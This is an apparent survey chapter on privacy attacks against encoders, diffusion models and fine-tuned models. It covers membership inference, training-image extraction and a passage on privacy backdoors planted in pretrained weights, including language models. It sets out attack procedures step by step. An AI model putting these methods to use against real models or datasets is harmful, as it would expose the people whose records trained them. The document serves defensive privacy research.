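Their bound on r shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/4), so a developer would need 16 times as many records to halve it. The bound depends on an assumption about how training chooses the generator's weights, and they consider that assumption unlikely to hold exactly. The formula's limit on AUC can also be very loose. For one of the genetic GANs that Olagoke and colleagues tested, a classifier told real records from generated ones with 97% accuracy, so r was at least about 0.94. At that value, the formula allows an AUC of up to 0.998, but the best attack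 they tried on that GAN reached only 0.66.

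## Membership inference from encoders and diffusion models

A discriminator gives every record a score that an attacker can use directly. An encoder returns only a list of numbers, none of which measures how familiar the record is, and a diffusion model's network returns an estimate of the noise in an image. But both networks train directly on the records and tend to perform their training task better on those records than on new ones. An attacker can therefore run a version of that task on a candidate record and measure how well the network performs.

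### Similarity between altered copies

Contrastive encoders such as SimCLR and MoCo aren't generative, because their training never requires them to produce data. They are a useful comparison because the first membership attack on image encoders trained without labels targeted them. If q and k are the feature vectors of two altered copies of one image, contrastive training adjusts the encoder to lower

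loss = −log [ e^(sim(q, k)/τ) / (e^(sim(q, k)/τ) + Σ e^(sim(q, z)/τ)) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The variable z runs over the vectors of other images, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as the vectors of the two copies move closer together and farther from those of other images. An overfitted encoder places copies of a training image closer together than copies of a new image.

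In 2021, Liu, Jia and colleagues built an attack called EncoderMI on this difference. According to *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker makes several altered copies of a candidate image and requests a feature vector for each. The attacker then compares every pair of vectors, which gives 45 similarities for ten copies, sorts the results and passes them to a small classifier trained on images whose membership is known. The attack needs only the encoder's outputs, but it repeats the alterations that the developer used in training.

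Sun and colleagues ran EncoderMI against three successive versions of MoCo, training each encoder on 20,000 images for 2,000 epochs. The attacker knew 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members and had to classify another 8,000 of each. Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, a classifier trained on the feature vector. They measured feature quality by labelling new images according to the training images with the most similar features. The table gives their results on CIFAR-100 for two network designs.

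| Encoder | Feature quality | EncoderMI accuracy | Accuracy from the vector itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MoCo v1 | 42.7% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2 | 52.3% | 59.2% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v3 | 52.1% | 74.7% | 75.5% |
| ViT-Small, MoCo v1 | 41.6% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| ViT-Small, MoCo v2 | 50.9% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| ViT-Small, MoCo v3 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 78.8% |

They conclude that encoders with better features usually leak more. The overall trend supports this, and larger networks had both better features and more leakage. But feature quality doesn't reliably predict leakage. With ResNet-18, version 3 leaked far more than version 2 although its features were no better, and with ViT-Small, version 2 had much better features than version 1 and leaked no more. Better features probably don't cause the leakage themselves. A training method that fits its data more closely can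 improve the features and also memorise more, but more memorisation doesn't always come with better features. Xiang and colleagues, for example, found that a diffusion model's features got worse as training continued.

The accuracy figures look more alarming than they are. Against MoCo v3 on ResNet-18, EncoderMI caught 76% of members but also flagged 26% of non-members, so its precision would be only 24% if a tenth of the candidates were members. Sun and colleagues also list true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but these don't appear to be separate measurements. In their CIFAR-100 results for these encoders, each listed rate equals 0.1% multiplied by the ratio of true to false positives at the attack's ordinary threshold, up to rounding. For EncoderMI against MoCo v3, the ratio is 2.9 and the listed rate is 0.29%. Linear interpolation between zero and the result at the ordinary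 threshold would give the same number, so we don't know how many members the attacks would catch under a strict threshold.

The researchers also found that members had shorter feature vectors than non-members, on average. An attack using length alone needs one query per image instead of ten. Against a larger encoder, ResNet-50 with MoCo v3, it was right 96.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for EncoderMI. A provider could remove this signal by scaling every vector to the same length, but that would not affect EncoderMI, because cosine similarity does not depend on length.

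### Filling in a masked image

An overfitted masked autoencoder should fill in the hidden patches of its training images more accurately than those of new images. But developers usually release the encoder without the decoder that fills in the patches, so an attacker has to supply one.

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling*, assume that the attacker has the encoder's weights, knows what share of each image the developer masked, and has other images from the same distribution as the training data. Their attack works as follows:

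1. Train a shadow encoder and decoder on half of those images.
2. Compare the shadow model's errors on that half with its errors on the other half, and choose the threshold that best separates them.
3. Attach the shadow decoder to the target encoder, and continue training the decoder while the encoder stays fixed.
4. Mask a candidate image, fill it in, and label it a member if the mean squared error is below the threshold.

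On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 73% of the time against an encoder with 86 million parameters, 82% with 307 million and 89% with 632 million. For the smallest encoder, accuracy rose from 52% after 100 epochs of training to 73% after 500. Accuracy also rose with the difficulty of the training task, from 52% when 10% of each image was masked to 76% when 90% was masked. Li and colleagues report no results at a low false-positive rate.

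The attacker's decoder doesn't have to match the original exactly, but the match matters more than the researchers suggest. The original decoder had eight layers. Against the smallest encoder, the attack's accuracy stayed between 69% and 73% when the attacker's decoder had four to twelve layers. Against the largest, it fell from 89% with eight layers to 76% with ten.

They also adapted EncoderMI by masking each image in ten different ways and comparing the resulting vectors. This attack was right 50% to 51% of the time. Masked training does not reward an encoder for giving differently masked copies the same features, so there is little reason to expect members' vectors to be more similar than non-members'. An attacker therefore has to know how an encoder was trained before choosing an attack. A classifier trained on the encoder's inner layers and output was right 55% to 83% of the time, which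 was still worse than the reconstruction attack. An attack with access only to a downstream classifier did little better than guessing in most tests.

### Denoising error

A diffusion model needs no substitute decoder, because its network already performs the training task. The basic attack adds noise ε to a candidate image x, as in training, and measures how wrong the network's estimate of the noise is:

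T(x, t) = ‖ε_θ(α_t x + σ_t ε, t) − ε‖

A small error in the noise estimate suggests that the image was in the training set. Li, Kumar and Pathak used the same error to classify images by label, but here the attacker compares it with a threshold. The attacker must be able to submit a noisy image, choose the noise level and read the noise estimate. Anyone with the weights can do this, but most online image generators return only finished pictures.

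Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, explain the signal by working out the best possible denoiser for a finite set of training images x₁, x₂, and so on. Given a noisy image x_t, its noise estimate is

ε*(x_t) = (x_t − α_t Σ r_i x_i) / σ_t

The weights r_i add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(−‖x_t − α_t x_i‖² / (2σ_t²)), so training images close to the input get the most weight. With very little noise, nearly all the weight falls on the nearest training image. If the candidate is a member, that image is the candidate, and the estimate is almost exact. Otherwise, the denoiser's estimate is close to a different image.

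Looking only at the error can still mislead an attacker. Suppose that the training set contains just two "images", the numbers −1 and 1, and the candidate is 0. The two are equally close, so their weighted average is 0, which matches the candidate perfectly although it isn't a member. Do and Alabi therefore measure the expected squared distance between the candidate and the training images behind the average, which splits into two parts:

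expected squared distance = (distance to the average)² + spread of the images around it

This sum is 0 + 1 = 1 for the candidate 0 and, with little noise, close to 0 for the member 1. The DIME attack estimates the distance from the size of the network's noise estimates near the candidate, and the spread from how those estimates change when the attacker changes the input slightly. It uses images of known membership to set the weight of each part. Real networks only approximate the best denoiser, which would generate nothing but copies of its training data.

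*Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (Li, Chen and Fan, 2025) describes an attack that adds about a tenth of the usual noise to an image, runs five denoising steps and measures how much the five noise estimates differ. The estimates are more consistent for images from the training set. Most of the gain comes from keeping the image recognisable. On CIFAR-10, the attack's AUC was 0.957 with noise at a tenth of the usual strength and 0.806 at full strength.

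In *Noise as a Probe*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) infer membership without reading noise estimates. They exploit a flaw in how Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, adds noise in training. At the highest noise level, about 7% of the original signal's amplitude remains, so the network learns to use traces of an image in what should be pure noise. The attacker runs a public pretrained model's denoising process backwards on the candidate image to get starting noise that carries traces of it. They then send this noise and the image's caption to a fine-tuned version of the model and compare the resulting picture with the candidate. Pictures made from members' noise are closer to the originals.

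The table compares the attacks. The last column gives the share of members caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | What the attacker gets back | Queries per image | Members caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loss test | Noise estimate | 1 | 3–7% on CIFAR-10 |
| Noise aggregation, October 2025 | Noise estimates | 5 | 29% on CIFAR-10 |
| Chosen starting noise, January 2026 | A finished picture | 1 | 14–22% on four fine-tuning datasets |
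| DIME, August 2026 | Noise estimates | 2, 11 or 31 | 31%, 47% or 51% on CIFAR-10 |

An earlier attack, SecMI, needed about 12 queries and identified 9% to 10% of members on CIFAR-10. The table is only a rough guide to which of the two newest CIFAR-10 attacks is better, because Do and Alabi didn't test noise aggregation, and even the basic test had an AUC of 0.72 in one study and 0.84 in the other. The gains depend on the data. Noise aggregation identified 9.7% of members on CIFAR-100, against 9.3% for SecMI, and DIME identified at most 19% on a set of celebrity photographs.

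The January 2026 attack matters because of the access it needs, not because of its accuracy. Lian and colleagues tested it on versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on between 416 and 2,500 images, where its average AUC was 0.85. The best earlier attack that used only finished images averaged 0.70 and required the attacker to train shadow models. The new attack works only if the service lets users set the starting noise, as common software libraries do, so a provider can block it by always choosing the noise itself. It also depends on the caption. On one dataset, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.64 when the attacker had to use captions generated by another model.

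In Do and Alabi's experiments, differential privacy stopped all five noise-estimate attacks. Do and Alabi trained models on 1,000 celebrity photographs with ε set to 1, 4 or 10, and the attacks had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.53, compared with 0.75 to 0.87 without differential privacy. At ε = 10, the formal guarantee allows an attacker to identify every member at a false-positive rate of 1%, so the protection against these attacks was much better than the guarantee.

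### Hidden states and early signs of memorisation

Someone with the weights can also read a network's hidden states, the activations of its inner layers. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Shailesh K (2026) tested whether these states help membership inference against a language model that learns by restoring masked words. Shailesh K fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter model separately on 1,000 texts from each of six sources, including Wikipedia and GitHub. To test a text, the attacker masks 5%, 20%, 35% and 50% of it and records 46 numbers. Eight of these describe hidden states, including how far they have moved from those of the model before fine-tuning. Others describe the error at each level of masking and how uncertain the predictions are. A classifier then combines all 46.

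The attack's average AUC was 0.88. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 27% of members, compared with 5% for an earlier attack that used only the model's predictions. The comparison at this rate is imprecise because 1% of the 300 non-members per source is only three texts.

The hidden states contributed little to this result. Removing the four error measurements lowered the average AUC by 0.13, more than removing any other group. When the classifier was trained on shadow models instead, it reached an AUC of 0.86 with all 46 numbers and 0.84 with just eight, which covered errors and uncertainty. An attacker could compute those eight from the model's predictions, without access to its inner layers. The shadow models' data came from the same six sources as the target data, though Shailesh K describes it as coming from unrelated domains. The attack may therefore transfer less well to an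 unfamiliar subject.

Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on small sets of 512 to 8,192 images and examined them repeatedly during training. The networks began to treat training images differently from held-out ones before any copies of training images appeared in their output. A developer therefore can't rule out memorisation by checking a model's output for copies.

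The researchers measure how denoising behaves around an image, rather than the network's hidden states. If the network has memorised an image, denoising tends to pull nearby points toward it. The region where this happens is called a basin. The researchers place points around an image and check whether the denoising directions lead inward. They also add increasing amounts of noise until denoising no longer restores the image, which indicates the size of its basin. Both measurements separated training images from held-out images, on average, before the first copy appeared. The time at which this separation began grew roughly in proportion to the number of training images.

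A gap between averages doesn't show how reliably an attacker could classify a single image. Verma and colleagues also found basins around images that matched no single training image, mostly early in training, so a basin alone doesn't prove membership. Still, the early separation is consistent with the loss-based attacks, which don't require the model to generate a copy. Repeated noising and denoising also recovered some whole training images from models whose ordinary output contained none.

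### Members and non-members from different sources

As with LOGAN's retinal photographs, members and non-members may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. If the members are photographs from before 2020 and the non-members are newer, an attack can succeed by recognising images from newer phones instead of detecting membership. Drawing both groups from the same distribution avoids this. But researchers testing a large public model often don't know which similar images it didn't train on, so they take their non-members from elsewhere.

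Li and colleagues' test of noise aggregation on Stable Diffusion has this problem. It used 1,000 members from LAION, a collection of web images, and 1,000 non-members from COCO, a separate set of photographs. The basic loss test caught 24% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, far more than the 3% to 5% it caught on models trained on small datasets in the same study, although its AUC was lower. Noise aggregation caught only 8%. The researchers attribute the basic test's result to overfitting, but the experiment can't distinguish this from another explanation, that some LAION images, such as logos on plain backgrounds, are easy to denoise whether or not the model trained on them.

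Tests on other public models have similar weaknesses. Sun and colleagues tested their vector-length attack on the official MoCo encoders, using ImageNet photographs as members and tiny CIFAR-100 images as non-members. The attack's accuracy of up to 78% may therefore reflect differences between the two kinds of image rather than membership. Do and Alabi took their ImageNet non-members from ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected later to imitate the original. ImageNetV2 is a much closer match than CIFAR-100, but the members and non-members still don't come from a random split of one dataset.

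The main experiments on models the researchers trained themselves mostly avoid the objection. For the MoCo encoders in the table above and the masked autoencoders, members and non-members came from the same datasets. Noise aggregation and DIME both used random halves of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Lian and colleagues split each fine-tuning dataset into members and non-members.

The language-model result is less certain. Shailesh K used a benchmark that filters texts so that members and non-members share few long runs of words. This removes non-members that are near-duplicates of members, but the non-members that remain may be unusual in style or subject. Running the same attack on the base model could test for this, as long as that model had trained on neither group, because any success would then come from differences between the two groups of texts.

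The cleanest results therefore come from models trained or fine-tuned on tens of thousands of records at most, often for hundreds of epochs. Leakage about a typical record is much less certain for encoders and diffusion models trained on millions of records. A developer could measure it by setting aside a random share of the records before training, then running the attacks on both the training records and those set aside. Outsiders can't easily do this for a finished model, because they don't know which records the developer left out.

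## What a fine-tuned model reveals about the data behind it

A fine-tuned model learns from two training sets, one used for pretraining and one for fine-tuning. For example, a hospital might download an encoder that another institution pretrained on its patients' scans, then fine-tune it on 500 scans from the hospital's own patients to detect a rare disease. Publishing the detector may expose information about both institutions' patients.

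### Upstream records, from predictions alone

Membership attacks on classifiers usually rely on the model's confidence in a record's correct label, but a fine-tuned model may not have that label. For example, a photograph of a dugong has no correct label in a model whose categories include elephants, platypuses and scissors but not dugongs. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that pretraining on the photograph can still affect a fine-tuned model's predictions for it. When the photograph was in the pretraining data, fine-tuned models were more confident in "elephant" and "platypus", while their confidence in "scissors" hardly changed.

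Their attack, TMI, therefore uses the model's confidence in every category:

1. Pretrain 128 shadow models, each on a random half of a dataset like the upstream one, so that about 64 of them have trained on the candidate record.
2. Fine-tune each shadow model on data like the downstream data.
3. Send eight randomly altered copies of the candidate to every shadow model and record all the confidences.
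4. Train a classifier to distinguish the answers of models that trained on the candidate from those of models that did not.
5. Send the candidate to the target model and apply the classifier to its answers.

The attacker needs only query access to the target, but must know its architecture and training procedure and have data resembling both training sets. Pretraining 128 models also takes a lot of compute.

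The table shows the results for image classifiers. Tiny ImageNet and Caltech 101 are collections of photographs. For comparison, the last two rows show the results of a standard attack on the upstream model itself.

| Upstream data → downstream task | Weights changed by fine-tuning | Members caught at 0.1% false positives | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-100 with broader categories | Final layer only | 5.7% | 16.1% |
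| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | Final layer only | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 62% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 90% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-100 → pet breeds | All | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet → Caltech 101 | Final layer only | 20.7% | 41.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet → Caltech 101 | 34% | 11.0% | 26.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet → Caltech 101 | 96% | 7.7% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-100, upstream model | None | 15.6% | 22.9% |
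| Tiny ImageNet, upstream model | None | 37.2% | 60.1% |

Models leaked most when fine-tuning changed only the final layer, because all the other weights still came directly from upstream training. Changing almost all the weights reduced the leak but didn't remove it. In the worst case, the attack identified 20.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If a tenth of the candidates were members, its precision would be about 96%, which just meets the standard Jebreel and colleagues set for a reliable attack. None of the other downstream results meets that standard.

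Abascal and colleagues explain the role of task similarity with a simpler problem. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the mean of a small dataset, and improves the estimate by mixing in the mean of a large, related one:

estimate = α × (mean of the large dataset) + (1 − α) × (mean of the small dataset)

When the two populations are more alike, the best α is larger and the published estimate reveals more about the large dataset. In an example with 12,000 numbers per record, the best α was 0.77 for two similar populations, and a membership attack on the large dataset had an AUC of 0.96. For less similar populations, the best α was 0.51 and the AUC was 0.78. The low figure for pet breeds fits this explanation, but fine-tuning also changed every weight in that test, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the unfamiliar task.

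The earlier *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (2020) concluded that a downstream model does not leak upstream membership. The TMI results suggest that that study's attacks missed the leak. On Caltech 101, an attack that used only the model's highest confidence score had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while TMI reached 0.91 against the same models.

Abascal and colleagues also tested a generative upstream model, Transformer-XL, which learned next-token prediction from Wikipedia articles. After they fine-tuned it to sort texts by topic, TMI identified 3.4% of the upstream members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than the image results. They lacked the resources to pretrain shadow models, so they trained a single classifier on answers from fine-tuned copies of the public model. Their description suggests that its training data included labelled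 answers for the same texts they tested. If so, the classifier may have classified some texts correctly because it recognised them.

### Why private fine-tuning leaves upstream data exposed

The guarantee from differentially private fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning records. The upstream weights are the same with or without any one of those records, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much an upstream record may have affected those weights.

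Abascal and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-100 with broader categories. Under strict differential privacy (ε = 0.5), TMI identified 3.3% of upstream members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.7% without it. They attribute the small drop to the model's lower accuracy on its task.

A person whose record is in both the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets may have less protection than the privacy guarantee suggests. At ε = 0.5, an attack on a fully private model could identify at most 0.16% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. TMI identified 2.5% of the records that appeared in both datasets. The guarantee still holds, because it only limits the additional leakage from the second use of the record. But large web collections make such overlaps likely, and the person would have little reason to suspect one. Only private pretraining would protect the upstream records.

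### Comparing hidden layers

An attacker with the downstream model's weights can also examine its inner layers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, train a shadow model from scratch on data like the downstream data. Only the real downstream model inherited weights from upstream, so they treat differences between the two models' hidden features as traces of the upstream data. The attacker prepares three sets of reference vectors:

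- For downstream members, the real model's features for images like those in its fine-tuning set.
- For upstream members, the difference between the two models' features for the same images.
- For non-members, the real model's features for images of random noise.

The attacker then classifies a candidate by the distances between its features and these references, using median distances as thresholds.

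Wu and colleagues pretrained classifiers on ImageNet and fine-tuned them separately on CIFAR-100, photographs of flowers, and photographs of cats and dogs. With one network design, DenseNet169, the attack correctly identified whether an image was in the ImageNet training data 59%, 67% and 73% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 77% of the time when the attacker had the upstream model itself. The attack's precision and recall imply false-positive rates of 46%, 33% and 26% on the three fine-tuned models, so if members were rare, most of the images it flagged as members would not be.

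As with TMI, keeping more of the upstream weights increased the leak. For cats and dogs, accuracy with a ResNet50 rose from 64% with two of its five parts frozen to 81% with four frozen. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper gives both 66% and 73% for three frozen parts.

The attack's explanation is also open to doubt. Two networks trained separately can learn the same feature in different positions, so their hidden layers would differ even if neither had any upstream data. Random noise is a poor substitute for the ordinary photographs an attacker would need to rule out. TMI is better evidence of an upstream leak because it compares models trained with and without the candidate.

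Neither study used a generative image model upstream. TMI needs only a classifier's predictions, so an attacker could apply it unchanged to a classifier built on a discriminator, a masked autoencoder or a diffusion model, but the amount of leakage might be very different. For instance, the strong results against discriminators relied on the real-or-generated score, which a classifier built on a discriminator's features doesn't return.

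### Records used for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are often small, which makes them easy to overfit. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) compared seven attacks on fine-tuned image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) was the strongest in most settings.

LiRA uses shadow models, half of them trained on the candidate record. The attacker rescales each model's confidence in the correct label so that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, and calculates

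ratio = p(target's score | trained with the record) / p(target's score | trained without it)

Suppose a scan's score averages 6 in shadow models that trained on it and 4 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target's score is 6, the likelihood ratio is e² ≈ 7.4, which is evidence of membership. For an easier scan, the averages might be 9.0 and 8.9. A score of 9 would give a ratio of about 1, so the attacker would learn almost nothing even though the target's confidence was higher.

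The next table gives the median results for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, with only a new final layer trained on CIFAR-100. The loss test flags images on which the model's error is unusually low.

| Training images per class | LiRA, members caught at 0.1% false positives | LiRA, at 1% | Loss test, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84% | 97% | 33% |
| 16 | 54% | 71% | 7% |
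| 32 | 39% | 57% | 3% |
| 64 | 30% | 42% | 2% |
| 128 | 21% | 31% | 1% |
| 256 | 11% | 19% | 1% |

With up to 128 images per class, LiRA's precision would exceed 95% if a tenth of the candidates were members. A developer who ran only the loss test on that model would find no leak. Leakage depends on the dataset as well as the number of images. With 128 images per class and a 1% false-positive rate, LiRA identified 31% of members on CIFAR-100 but 12% on CIFAR-10.

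Bai and colleagues used PatchCamelyon, a set of small tissue images in two classes, to test much larger training sets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LiRA caught 10% of members with 256 images per class and did no better than guessing with 16,384. The inverse Hessian attack (IHA) caught 3% to 5% of members with 8,192 or more images per class. It did better than LiRA on the largest sets, but its lead was small and varied widely between models. IHA uses gradients and the curvature of the loss to judge whether the model's weights fit better with the record or without it. It needs the weights and every other training record, so it is more useful to a developer testing their own model than to an outsider.

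Bai and colleagues conclude that developers can choose how much of a network to fine-tune without worrying about privacy, because the strongest attacks do about equally well either way. But in their smallest test, which used a ResNet and 16 CIFAR-10 images per class, the LiRA attack identified 51% of the fine-tuning images at a 1% false-positive rate when only the final layer was trained, and 98% when all the weights were. These figures are imprecise because the test had so few images, but leakage matters most when fine-tuning sets are small.

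These upstream models were also classifiers. The results for training only the final layer should still apply fairly well to features from a generative model, because the attacker targets a linear classifier on frozen features in both cases. The amount of leakage would depend on how well the features suit the new task.

### Confident predictions for non-members

Classifiers often give very high confidence to images they have never trained on. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that this makes attacks based on confidence unreliable. They trained a ResNet-18 on 12,500 CIFAR-10 images and labelled an image a member of the training set if the model's highest confidence passed a threshold. The attack caught 92% of members but also flagged 45% of non-members. If a tenth of the candidates were members,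 only 19% of the images it flagged would be members. Across three networks and three simple attacks, the false-positive rate was between 45% and 60%.

Non-members from other sources caused the same problem. The attacks flagged as members more than a third of the images from STL-10, a similar collection of photographs, and many images that a StyleGAN2 model had generated to resemble the training data. A generator can produce unlimited images like these, so Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that there may be no meaningful membership attack. They also found that reducing a classifier's overconfidence can increase leakage. One way of doing this, label smoothing, raised the attack's AUC on a dog-breed classifier from 0.78 to 0.86.

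Measuring attacks at a low false-positive rate addresses much of this objection. Hintersdorf and colleagues chose thresholds that balanced the two error rates. Each of their attacks used one shadow model and applied the same rule to every image. The loss test in the table above has the same weakness, and it failed under a strict threshold. LiRA compares the target model's confidence on an image with that of shadow models that did and didn't train on it, so high confidence alone isn't enough to flag a non-member.

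But a false-positive rate measured on one dataset applies only to similar records. An attack that flags 0.1% of new CIFAR-100 images might flag a far larger share of generated images or near-copies of members. Someone checking a scan from the same hospital as the training data can reasonably rely on the measured rate, but someone presenting a membership result in court would have to show that the rate holds for the kind of image in dispute. The objection also remains strong against the hidden-layer attack, since Wu and colleagues give no results at a low false-positive rate.

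### Fine-tuned image generators

Pang and Wang (2023), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, started from a generative image model, Stable Diffusion v1-5, but looked only for leaks about the fine-tuning data. Their attacker sends an image's caption to the fine-tuned model several times, uses an image encoder to measure how closely each generated picture resembles the original, and gives the similarities to a classifier trained with a shadow model. If the attacker has the image but no caption, a captioning model can supply one. Unlike the attack by Lian and colleagues, this one doesn't require control of the starting noise.

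The attack had AUCs of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.93 on models fine-tuned with celebrity portraits, Wikipedia images and everyday photographs, respectively. In some of Pang and Wang's scenarios, half of the attacker's own data came from the real fine-tuning set, which an outsider would rarely have. Training with differential privacy defended against the attack.

They also examined seven fine-tuned image generators from Civitai, a model-sharing site. Each was made to imitate an artist or style. The attack's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.91, but the "members" were images in the style the model imitated, and the non-members were unrelated images. A model trained on half of van Gogh's paintings would probably give high similarities for the other half too. The test can therefore suggest that someone used an artist's work, but not which pictures they used.

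### Upstream models altered to leak

The attacks described so far exploit unintended leaks. An upstream supplier can also plant a privacy backdoor, altering a model so that it leaks the data of whoever fine-tunes it. Unlike a backdoor that changes a model's predictions, a privacy backdoor doesn't need to make the model give wrong answers.

Ordinary fine-tuning blends small contributions from many records into the same weights, which makes any one record hard to recover. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors: Stealing Data with Corrupted Pretrained Models*, showed that a supplier can tamper with the pretrained weights so that fine-tuning stores some individual records, which the supplier could then reconstruct from the fine-tuned model. They built such backdoors for several kinds of model, including transformers, which underlie most language models and many image encoders.

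*Privacy Backdoors: Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models* (2024) describes tampering that makes membership inference on the customer's records much more precise. The tampering works on image encoders and two kinds of language model, so a developer who downloads an encoder only for its features could also be a target.

Privacy backdoors can also reduce the protection that a loose differential privacy guarantee gives in practice. Honestly trained models can leak far less than the guarantee allows, as in Do and Alabi's experiments, but Feng and Tramèr found that attacks on a tampered model can come close to the limit. A developer who counts on leakage staying well below that limit is therefore also trusting the upstream supplier not to have tampered with the model.

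Publishing checksums, short codes calculated from a model's file, lets customers confirm they have the original version. This makes it harder for a third party to pass off an altered copy, but doesn't help if the supplier is dishonest. A customer who can't trust the supplier can fine-tune with a small ε, because the guarantee for the fine-tuning records holds whatever weights the training starts from.

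## Recovering training data and inputs from models and features

Even a model that nobody has tampered with can leak whole training records. Feature inversion, a separate attack that reconstructs an input from its feature vector, can expose anyone whose data passes through an encoder, not only the people whose records trained it. For example, if a hospital runs a new patient's scan through a public encoder and stores the features, someone who steals them may be able to rebuild much of the scan. The thief could not extract the scan from the encoder alone, because the encoder was not trained on it.

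### Extracting images from diffusion models

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recovered training images from Stable Diffusion by generating a huge number of pictures and looking for repeats. A diffusion model starts each picture from fresh noise, so one prompt normally produces many different pictures. If several come out nearly identical, the model has probably memorised a training image. The attack works as follows:

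1. Compare the 160 million training images by their CLIP features, and pick the 350,000 with the most near-duplicates.
2. Use the caption of each one as a prompt and generate 500 pictures, for a total of 175 million.
3. Divide every picture into 16 tiles, and treat two pictures as near-identical only if even their least similar pair of matching tiles is close. This avoids false matches between pictures that merely share a grey background.
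4. Flag a prompt if at least ten of its pictures are all near-identical to one another.

The last step is a membership test that needs only the model's output. The researchers then checked the flagged pictures against the training set. They counted a picture a as a copy of a training image b if

√(Σ(a_i − b_i)² / d) ≤ 0.15

where d is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1. By this rule they extracted 94 images. Inspecting the top 1,000 candidates by eye added 13 near-copies. The paper gives the total as 109, although these figures add up to 107. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person.

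Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, but the attack covered only heavily duplicated images, so this doesn't show that unique ones are safe. Nasr and colleagues therefore also targeted outliers, images whose CLIP features were unusually far from those of their neighbours. They recovered none of the 10,000 they tried to extract from Stable Diffusion, but 3 of 500 from Imagen, a larger Google model. Each of the three appeared only once in Imagen's training data.

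They also recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images from Imagen and concluded that it memorises more than Stable Diffusion. The outlier test is better evidence for this than the count of 23, which is hard to compare with the Stable Diffusion result because that attack covered 350,000 images, most of them less heavily duplicated than the top 1,000.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, achieved similar results with far less computation, and extracted images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. He also found copies that reproduce most of a training image but differ in part of it, so comparing whole images can miss them. Systems trained on data with duplicates removed still produced such copies.

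Comparable counts of copied training images are hard to find for the image generators of 2025 and 2026, and hard to produce because confirming a copy requires searching the training set, which commercial developers seldom publish. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods all relied on aids such as captions, the training set or several models trained on different data.

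People who publish fine-tuned image generators often release information that helps attackers extract the training data. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attacker who downloads the fine-tuned weights and the public model they were fine-tuned from. Some publishers also post the training captions. If captions are missing, an attacker can partly recover them from the weights.

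### Diffusion models compared with GANs

Nasr and colleagues generated about a million pictures from each of seven published models trained on CIFAR-10 and looked for copies of training images. A fixed distance threshold fails on such small pictures, because any two blue skies are close. They used a relative distance instead:

relative distance = distance to the nearest training image / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest)

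Suppose a generated image of the sky is 0.06 from its nearest training image and an average of 0.07 from its nearest 50. Its relative distance is about 1.7. A generated image of a car that is 0.07 from its nearest training image and an average of 0.20 from its nearest 50 has a relative distance of 0.7. The car is more likely to be a copy, even though it is farther from its nearest training image.

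| Model | Type | Training images copied | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |
| DDPM, OpenAI's version | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM, original | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |

The diffusion model copied twice as many training images as the GAN when their image quality was equal. Olagoke and colleagues cite a gap of up to five times, but in these results the gap is that large only for GANs with worse images. Even the highest count is 0.6% of the 50,000 training images. Nasr and colleagues also conclude that better generators tend to memorise more. This pattern is weak among the GANs, since DiffBigGAN made better images than E2GAN but copied fewer training images.

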